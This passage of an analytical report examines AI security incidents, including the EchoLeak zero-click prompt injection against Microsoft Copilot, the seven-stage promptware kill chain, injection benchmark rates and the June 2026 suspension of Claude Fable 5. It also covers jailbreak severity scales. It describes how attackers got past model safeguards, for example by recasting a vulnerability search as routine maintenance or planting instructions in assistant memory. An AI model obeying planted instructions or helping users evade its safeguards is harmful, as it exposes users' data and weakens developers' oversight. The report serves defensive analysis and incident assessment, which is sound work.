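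Fixing one attack route does not remove the underlying weakness. Brodt and colleagues list an August 2024 demonstration that extracted login codes through the same Microsoft product, and another attack on Microsoft Copilot in January 2026. A later advisory from the Microsoft Security Response Center, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, has the same title as EchoLeak's, but this does not establish a shared cause. An engineer would need further evidence before counting the later flaw as a prompt injection.

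The literature can also give the impression that criminals exploited the flaw. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper about it, is subtitled "First Real-World Zero-Click Prompt Injection Exploit in a Production LLM System". Copilot was in commercial use, but the only known attack was the researchers' own, so the actor and the harm in EchoLeak's failure chain remain conjecture.

### The promptware kill chain

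A kill chain divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for a place to interrupt it. The defence company Lockheed Martin published a well-known version for computer intrusions in 2011. Brodt and colleagues adapt the idea to promptware, their term for prompts that behave like malicious software by exploiting an application's language model. Their chain has seven stages. The table gives their classification of EchoLeak and one defence they list for each stage.

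| Stage | What happens | EchoLeak | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | A crafted email | Screening of incoming text |
| Privilege escalation | The attack gets past a limit that would otherwise block it; jailbreaking belongs here | Automatic mixing of the email with internal content | Training the model to give some sources of instructions priority |
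| Reconnaissance | The planted text makes the model look for useful data and tools | None | None listed |
| Persistence | The instructions survive beyond one exchange, in stored data or the assistant's memory | The email stays in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it | Screening of stored content |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions to an assistant already under his influence | None | Screening of text fetched from the internet |
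| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | None | Limiting the agent to the tools each step needs |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what he came for, such as data, money or control of a computer | Theft of data | Running the agent's actions in an isolated environment |

Jailbreaking comes second because "privilege" here means the model's willingness to use an ability that its developer trained it to withhold. One email can both inject the instructions and carry the jailbreak that overcomes the model's refusal. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that an injection alone may be enough when the planted instructions ask for something the model would do anyway.

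That concession raises a doubt about their entry for EchoLeak. Under privilege escalation, they record that Copilot automatically combined the email with internal material. This is a weakness in the product's design, and it involves no refusal for a jailbreak to overcome. Under a strict reading of their definition, the second stage should be empty or have a different name.

The persistence entry is also doubtful. In ordinary malware, persistence means that the attacker keeps a foothold after breaking in. The EchoLeak email waited in the mailbox before Copilot read it, and if that counts as persistence, so does almost any unread malicious email. It also puts persistence before initial access, which Brodt and colleagues define as complete only when the text reaches the model. They allow for this, writing that attackers may skip, merge or reorder stages and that the chain is not "a rigid taxonomy".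 But without the two doubtful entries, EchoLeak has two stages instead of four.

This matters because the paper's main empirical claim, that attacks have grown longer, rests on counting stages. Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They count at least 15 with four or more stages in the introduction and at least 21 in the abstract, while their breakdown by period adds up to 22. In that breakdown, none of the three attacks from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025 and early 2026. The rise from 58% to 71% between the last two periods is too small to mean much with so few cases, especially since one debatable entry can move an attack from three stages to four. The sample consists of prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so it shows what is possible rather than what criminals usually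 do.

The stages describe some attacks very well. In an October 2024 demonstration, a researcher planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made it return repeatedly to a web page for new orders. The terms "persistence" and "command and control" describe this exactly, and they suggest, respectively, checking what enters the memory and checking what the assistant fetches. The EchoLeak entries are similarly useful if an engineer reads them as a list of places to intervene. Brodt and colleagues find far fewer published defences for the later stages than for the first two, and warn that the strongest preventive measures make a product less useful.

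### Attacks that end in a single answer

The scheme works less well for the typical jailbreak, in which a user gets one forbidden answer and stops. Brodt and colleagues include such attacks by treating the user's own prompt as a "direct" prompt injection. This is a wider use of the term than usual, since injection normally contrasts with jailbreaking. It also means that the first stage, initial access, gives a defender almost no new information, because anyone with an account can put text into the model's context.

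Suppose a user obtains instructions for making a poison. In the promptware chain, this attack has an entry, a jailbreak and an objective, but the four stages between the jailbreak and the objective are blank. The chain ends with the attacker's success, so it leaves out the important questions of whether the instructions are correct, whether the user could have found them in a library, and whether he goes on to make the poison. A failure chain has links for these questions.

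Brodt and colleagues judge that early attacks of this kind had limited impact because the information they elicited was generally available elsewhere. This judgement concerns capability gain, which none of their seven stages captures, and it may not hold for a more knowledgeable model.

The number of stages is a poor guide to severity for the same reason. According to the paper, an application is safer, all else being equal, if it gives an attacker no memory to corrupt and no route to other systems. But a single answer that gave real help with a weapon could do far more damage than a five-stage attack that sent spam. The promptware chain is best kept for assistants that have memory, tools or access to other people's data, where its middle stages can apply.

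### Injection rates in December 2026

Planted instructions now work far more often on some models than on others. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests that includes a benchmark for this kind of attack. According to iAfrica, relaying a TechCrunch report, the chance of compromise within 15 attacks was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the most vulnerable model. Anthropic's models were nearly as resistant as Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

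Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse than closed ones. The difference matters more because Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for every customer at once, whereas a company that hosts an open model has to add and maintain its own protection.

Gray Swan (2026) says that it funds its own public tests and keeps editorial control. It also runs private evaluations for AI developers and built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, so it is fair to question its independence. An Nvidia model came last on the injection test, which is at least some evidence against favouritism.

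The attacks come from public competitions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), written for Gray Swan, describes one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model failed at least some of the time. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user. This demanding standard suits cases like EchoLeak, in which the victim would have noticed nothing.

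The number of attempts matters as much as the failure rate. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's tests from July 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.8 failed 0.5% of the time on one attempt and 5.5% within 15 attempts. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 5 were 0.2% and 2.0%. If the attempts were independent, the 15-attempt rate for Opus 4.8 would be 1 − 0.995¹⁵, or about 7.2%. The measured rate is lower, probably because some test scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts at them add little.

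In the July results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also at 20.0% within 15 attempts. These results should not be compared with the December figures to measure progress or decline, because Gray Swan's tracker now uses a second version of its injection benchmark.

An attacker with a list of addresses can make more than 15 attempts. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate, 1,000 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 86% of the time. The real figure would be lower, since attempts are not independent and a product's other defences might stop some of them. Even so, a company that sends confidential documents through an assistant cannot rely on the model's resistance alone. It also needs to restrict where the assistant can send data, which protects the documents even when an injection succeeds.

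## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic, which had released the model three days earlier, responded by switching it off for every customer. The response to the flaw did more visible damage than any known use of it, whereas Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak without interrupting its service. The dispute that followed was more about how dangerous the model was than about what it had done.

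Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

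### From release to restoration

Amazon's researchers found a way round the safeguards within days of the launch. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding in a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies, which it does not name, called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

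Accounts of 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

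In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post named after Anthropic's own, Willison (2026) recorded when access ended. His script queried the model about once a minute and received its last answer at 9:57 p.m. and an error at 9:59. Some later summaries confuse the order with the demand made in an earlier phone call. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order. By Anthropic's account, the 90-minute deadline came from the phone call, and Willison's log shows that users kept Fable 5 for more than four and a half hours after the order arrived.

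Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore access for approved organisations, which included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it relies on vetting its users, and a jailbreak of Fable 5's classifiers does not weaken that vetting.

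Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, according to Lutnick's letter as reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls, but Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so.

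### The Amazon report

The most detailed outside account of Amazon's finding comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with catalogued flaws and new code with deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the job as ordinary defensive maintenance. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts.

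Anthropic's account matches hers on the main point. The company says the model identified several vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Security teams write such code, called a proof of concept, to confirm that a flaw is real and that a patch works, but an attacker can also use it as a starting point. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that these centred on the proofs of concept (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)).

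Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, was less complete. It described "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention the exploit code. It also used the phrase "verbal evidence", which CNAS quoted and which is easy to misread as meaning that Anthropic had not seen the finding. Anthropic meant that the government had given it nothing in writing. The company had already read a report that it believed to be the basis of the order.

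Moussouris denies that the researchers bypassed anything, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the repair. Anthropic's later account, which calls it a bypass, is more convincing. If the developer meant to block a task and the model performed it when the request was framed differently, the safeguard failed, even if the task is useful to defenders. Moussouris has a stronger case when she argues that Anthropic should not have tried to block such work at all.

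The finding therefore has support from Anthropic and one expert it consulted, but Amazon has not publicly confirmed or described it. Amazon's spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's counsel on security risks and that "we don't share the details of these discussions". Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carries out such evaluations, but he did not give any findings.

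### Pliny's separate claim

Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny said that a method involving several AI agents had elicited useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, and posted screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt. The claim has no known connection to the Amazon report.

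Anthropic disputed the jailbreak claim, telling SecurityWeek that the examples showed someone coaxing the model to continue after it had declined, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models (SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). The company said that its classifiers work separately from the model and were still in place. It also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. According to Anthropic, a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous material.

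No one has independently confirmed either side's account. Pliny's screenshots cannot show which layers were active, and only Anthropic has the logs that could settle the matter. The fallback to Opus 4.8 might explain the disputed outputs, since a user who starts with Fable 5 may end up reading an answer from Opus 4.8. An incident record that includes such a screenshot should state which model produced the text, if that can be established.

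If Anthropic is right, Pliny got past only the model's refusal training, which is a jailbreak by OpenAI's definition but not by Anthropic's. However, Anthropic applied a stricter test to Pliny than to Amazon. It told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must give meaningful help towards a high-risk activity. Amazon's finding would not meet that standard either, yet Anthropic classed it as a minor jailbreak three weeks later.

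Reports of the two claims are easy to confuse. Schneier (2026) states in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that users overcame the model's restriction within days, and the headline could describe either one. An engineer who counted the post as a third incident, or as confirmation of Pliny's claim, would be adding evidence that does not exist.

### The safety margin and three kinds of jailbreak

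Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 depends on how it set the classifiers. It sorts cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. A request to find vulnerabilities is ambiguous, because attackers and defenders both need to find them. A request to build a chain of exploits is harmful. The classifiers block both kinds, along with a safety margin of similar requests that are probably benign. Because of this margin, a jailbreak can get past the classifiers without reaching anything harmful.

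Anthropic admitted in its launch post that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that some benign requests would trigger them. Security professionals were soon joking about how much the model refused, according to the open letter quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

With the margin in place, Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by how far past the fence they lead:

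| Kind of jailbreak | What it unblocks | Usual severity, in Anthropic's view | Status for Fable 5 on 30 June, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests within the safety margin, and sometimes ambiguous ones | Very unlikely to cause harm | Every jailbreak reported so far |
| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | Low to moderate | None reported |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | The most serious | None discovered |

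The scheme is useful because it separates whether a classifier made a mistake from whether the mistake let anything dangerous through, two questions that news reports tend to merge. The margin helps against techniques that carry a request slightly past the boundary. But a technique that makes a plainly harmful request look benign can cross the whole margin at once, in which case the margin's width makes little difference.

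Anthropic's description of the Amazon finding as a borderline case within the margin is also open to doubt. The company says the finding involved only routine defensive work, but its own explanation of the scheme gives finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, not a probably benign one. The exploit demonstration seems even closer to the harmful end, though one demonstration for one flaw is far short of a chain of exploits. "Minor" can still be the right label, because Anthropic allows minor jailbreaks to reach some ambiguous behaviour.

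The last column of the table also needs caution. CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, Britain's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. CNAS does not say what the jailbreak unblocked, so its account does not contradict Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But it suggests that expert testers had got further than a list of minor findings would imply.

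### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic tried to measure what the Amazon technique would give an attacker by testing other models on the same material. It reports that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model it tested could produce the one exploit demonstration, and the eight it names include Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

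This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report added almost no capability and little danger. Anyone who wanted those vulnerabilities and that demonstration could have obtained them from several other products, and on 12 June Anthropic said that other public models found the flaws without any bypass.

The comparison does not show that the safeguard worked, because a safeguard that can be bypassed is faulty even if the bypass exposes nothing harmful. Anthropic's decision to train a new classifier is hard to explain unless the old one missed something it was supposed to catch.

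It also does not show how much the technique could have unlocked on harder material. If Haiku 4.5 can write the demonstration, the test is too easy to show how Fable 5 differs from weaker models. To measure the gain, a tester would need to apply the technique to flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models cannot. Anthropic says that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it describes no test of that kind. The evidence supports its conclusion well for what Amazon's researchers obtained, but less well for what a more ambitious attacker might have obtained.

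Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it ran the comparison while its two best models were offline and needed a finding of no added danger. It published the names of the models it compared, but not the number of vulnerabilities, how often each model succeeded or how many attempts each one had.

The security leaders' open letter offers some outside support, stating that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi 2.7 can all replicate the capability. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the letter, had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute. However, Moussouris writes that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report when they signed. Her own account is more useful here because she had read the report and says that the researchers put the same requests to Opus as well as to Fable 5 and Mythos. This suggests that Amazon's experiment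 already included a weaker model.

### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that recognises the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, not variants of it, and Anthropic does not say how many trials it ran.

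The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how many more, but even a low rate of false alarms can matter when attacks are rare. If one coding request in 100,000 used the technique and the classifier wrongly blocked one legitimate request in 1,000, then out of a million requests it would stop about ten attacks and block about 1,000 legitimate requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the ten attackers would have gained.

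Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. For the material in Amazon's report, the new classifier may therefore change which model answers without denying the attacker anything. It makes more sense as protection against the untested possibility that the technique would work on harder targets, where Fable 5 could do what Opus 4.8 cannot.

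Moussouris had predicted that no one could remove the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic did block the technique, but this made the model worse for programmers doing much the same work as the defenders she had in mind.

### The failure chain

The six links of the failure chain look unusual for this incident, because the known sequence stops at a test result.

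| Link | What the public accounts support | Missing or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and aim | Amazon researchers testing the safeguards | Whether anyone else used the technique; what the other companies told officials |
| Access | Fable 5 was on general release | How Amazon's researchers reached it, and with what settings |
| Safeguard failure | Fable 5 refused a direct request, then did similar work when the researchers framed it as maintenance | Which layer refused at first; how many attempts the researchers made |
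| Capability obtained | Several vulnerabilities and one exploit demonstration, all within reach of weaker models | What the technique would yield on harder code |
| Act in the world | None known | Whether monitoring would have caught a real attacker |
| Harm | None known from the jailbreak. As a consequence of the official response, all customers lost Fable 5 for 18 days, and Mythos 5's partners lost it for at least two weeks | The cost to customers and to defensive work |

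An engineer should record the loss of service separately from harm that an attacker causes. Otherwise the incident will look like one of the most damaging jailbreaks, although no attacker appears in it. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose partners had legitimate access to the capabilities that the jailbreak supposedly exposed.

The sudden withdrawal of a model is a separate threat to a company that builds its products on it, with its own sequence of failures. In June, a tester's finding led to a disagreement about severity, then to a government order and a shutdown. Different measures would have interrupted this sequence. For instance, Anthropic could have kept American customers online if it had been able to verify nationality, because the order restricted only foreign nationals. Spencer Fane advises customers to cover such suspensions in their contracts and to ask suppliers how they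 would switch to another model.

### The case for suspending the model

Anthropic's own warnings supported a precautionary response. According to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company had considered Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April, too good at finding vulnerabilities for general release, and it described Fable as having similar capabilities. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those capabilities. An official who learned that the safeguards had a gap, but did not yet know how large it was, had some reason to assume the worst until someone had checked.

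This also explains why the administration treated Anthropic differently from its rivals. An official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they had not reached the level of Mythos. On that view it matters little that GPT-5.5 could produce the same output, because a gap in Fable 5's safeguards might expose much greater capabilities than a gap in GPT-5.5's.

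David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Amazon's position also lends the warning some weight, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in the model.

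Let *p* be the probability that the technique unlocks a serious capability, *H* the expected harm from one more day of public access if it does, and *L* the loss from a day's suspension. Suspension is worthwhile on any day when *pH* > *L*. When *H* is very large, even a small *p* can justify a pause. But *p* should change as people test the technique, so the argument for suspension is strongest in the first few days, and an eighteen-day suspension needs fresh evidence to support it.

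### The case that it was an overreaction

Critics dispute both *p* and *C*. They argue that the finding showed almost no added danger, and that the suspension harmed defenders by taking away a good tool. In the open letter, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, the signatories complain that the government acted "without any real risk to justify it", as quoted in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. If weaker models can already do that, withdrawing one product does little to stop criminals.

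Anthropic objected to the standard itself, arguing that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks and that requiring a recall after every narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. The first claim is widely accepted, and CNAS agrees that all models are vulnerable in principle. The second holds only if the government would apply the rule to every developer. The official who spoke to Axios had in mind a rule for models at the level of Mythos or above. That rule would affect fewer companies, but they would still be unable to comply.

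The speed of the demand is also hard to defend. Nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so the choice between fixing the flaw and withdrawing the model was effectively a demand to withdraw it. Sacks's complaint that Anthropic refused to do either is therefore less damaging, although the company could have voluntarily paused access while it investigated. Anthropic also reports that CAISI later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have gaps, but this is a strange verdict on the old ones from the body that Kessler named as the government's assessor. The public knows of the verdict through Anthropic, so it is not independent confirmation.

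The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor reported that suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos had played a part, though Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. An earlier feud over the Pentagon's use of Claude may also have contributed. Sacks denied any link, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The severity of the order is therefore not a reliable measure of how serious the jailbreak was.

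Lawyers questioned the order's legal basis. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs an export licence and takes effect without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because users send a question and receive an answer while the model itself stays on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, not foreigners in general. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, but the essay considers this argument strained. At least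 one company sued over the order on 23 June.

Kessler confirmed in July that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that no such review was required. Four members of the House had already asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind it. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other public models have the same capability and whether Commerce had judged them all by one standard. Anthropic's comparison is one party's answer to the first of these questions. A government test on the same material, and on harder material, would have been far more useful.

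CNAS takes no position on how serious the jailbreak was, and says the question was unsettled because there was no standing process for assessing it. It recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them and their variants, test them on models from across the industry and rate the risk. Anthropic and its partners have since begun to draft a severity scale for such ratings. After the rating, the government would choose a proportionate response, ranging from a patch, to wider corrections to the safeguards, to limiting access to verified users, to a complete public shutdown. In June the shutdown came first, and Commerce lifted its controls after Anthropic supplied a patch and promised closer cooperation.

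## How the severity of a jailbreak is rated

When Anthropic and the US government disagreed about Fable 5, they had no common scale for comparing their judgements. Anthropic published an early draft of one on 2 July 2026, the day after the model returned. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released another scale in November. 0DIN, which pays researchers for new jailbreaks, uses a third, which can rank the same jailbreaks in the opposite order.

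Developers need a way to rank jailbreaks because they can't prevent all of them. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. But proving that a bypass exists does not show how hard it is to find or whether it is useful to an attacker.

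### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points. The point ranges in this table come from *Anthropic造了套AI越狱「刑法」！你的请求，四种死法* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

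| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 0–4 |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Several kinds of attack | 0–2 |
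| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One simple prompt | 0–2 |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public | 0–2 |

Capability gain is worth up to four of the ten points. If the assessor gives it zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

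A universal jailbreak is not always severe, because universality affects only the breadth axis. A technique that unblocked every hacking task on an old, weak model could still be rated CJS-0, because the attacker would gain nothing from that model. Resilient Cyber obscures this distinction by describing Anthropic's scheme as five tiers that run from minor intrusions into the safety margin up to universal jailbreaks.

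Anthropic also separates two kinds of expertise: capability gain concerns skill at hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that only a very experienced prompter can operate may still produce work that would impress a professional hacker, in which case it scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the answers that work. Claude's output was unreliable in the 2025 espionage campaign, so the operators had to check its findings.

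The level given by the sum is provisional, and assessors may raise it but not lower it. Anthropic's examples of reasons to raise it are an output dangerous enough on its own to demand a response, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes materially worse in combination with other open findings. This rule stops a developer from lowering an inconvenient result after scoring, but the developer can still choose low scores on the axes, where there is most room for judgement.

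### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a piece of software that many programs use to keep logs. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* puts the share of digital assets that were vulnerable at the time of its discovery, in November 2021, at about 10%. In each of Anthropic's three scenarios, a jailbroken model finds this flaw. 新智元 reports the levels:

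- In December 2021, an ordinary user gets the model to find it by accident: CJS-4.
- In December 2021, a professional tester gets the same result with elaborate prompts: CJS-2.
- Today, somebody makes the same request: CJS-0.

The first two scenarios assume that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell at the time. Today every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. The model does the same thing in all three cases, but the tools available for comparison have changed.

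The first two scenarios take place in the same month, so the gap between them needs another explanation. 新智元 attributes it to the tester's knowledge, but Anthropic's axes suggest a different reason. If nothing else could find the flaw, the capability gain should be large in both cases, but the elaborate prompts make the tester's technique harder to use and discover. For example, four points for capability gain and none for anything else would total 4, while full marks for ease and discoverability would raise the total to 8. The tester's case also seems a good candidate for a higher final level, because Anthropic's example of an output that justifies raising the level is a new critical flaw in widely deployed software. CJS-2 is therefore best read as the computed level in that case.

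CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, rates the flaw itself, whereas CJS rates what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing means of finding it. A CJS-0 jailbreak can therefore reveal a very dangerous flaw. Log4Shell, for example, has a CVSS score of 10, the maximum, according to IBM, and an attacker who finds an unpatched server today can do as much damage to it as in 2021.

The same baseline partly determines what Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. Anthropic aims to block "high-risk dual use", which includes finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. It often allows "low-risk dual use", which includes finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already identify. A request can therefore move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one when a competitor releases a better model. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing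 Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says more generally that an advanced capability today "may become commonplace defensive practice in the future".

Critics can fairly object that, under this baseline, one developer's carelessness can improve another's ratings. Suppose a company releases a capable model to the public with no cyber safeguards. A jailbreak of a rival model that is no better at hacking then gives attackers nothing new, so that jailbreak's rating falls to zero even though the rival has fixed nothing. If several companies release such models, attackers as a whole become more dangerous while the ratings improve.

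For a single jailbreak, capability gain is the right measure when a developer is deciding whether to patch or withdraw a model, because doing either achieves little if attackers can switch to another. It is a poor measure of whether the world is becoming safer, so average CJS levels over several years should not be used as evidence of that.

A jailbreak's severity relative to the baseline can also rise over time. A technique that produces nothing new on today's model may still work on a successor that finds flaws no other tool can find. An engineer should record the model, the date and the comparison tools beside every score, and reassess the technique when a more capable model comes out. Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available "at the time of assessment", so its rule against lowering a level presumably applies within one assessment and does not prevent a new one.

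Anthropic compares the jailbreak with tools and information attackers already have, including "comparable publicly deployed resources". It is unclear whether this includes help that an attacker can get from another model only by jailbreaking it too. If it does, a technique that worked on every leading model could score zero on each of them, because the others would supply the same help. A sensible assessor would compare the jailbroken model with what other models provide without the new technique.

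### The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI companies support. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 is meant to give developers a common way to measure attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, according to Kumari in *Explained*. Like Anthropic's scale, it is about cyber misuse, so an engineer can't use either to rate a jailbreak that helps with, say, a biological weapon.

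*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a framework with four components, each scored from 0 to 3, which the Forum groups into severity and likelihood. The components include capability gain, the scope of the jailbreak and how easy it is to deploy. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the result. The Forum presents version 1.0 as a draft and has invited comments until 21 December 2026.

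The floor and the ceiling deal with a weakness of plain addition. Take two invented jailbreaks on Anthropic's scale:

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Jailbreak B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Jailbreak A gives expert hackers a severe new capability, but it works on only one vulnerability, needs a lot of skilled prompting and is still secret. Jailbreak B gives slight help with many kinds of attack to anyone who can copy a prompt from the internet. B gets the higher total, even if somebody publishes A, because that raises A's discoverability to 2 and its total to only 6.

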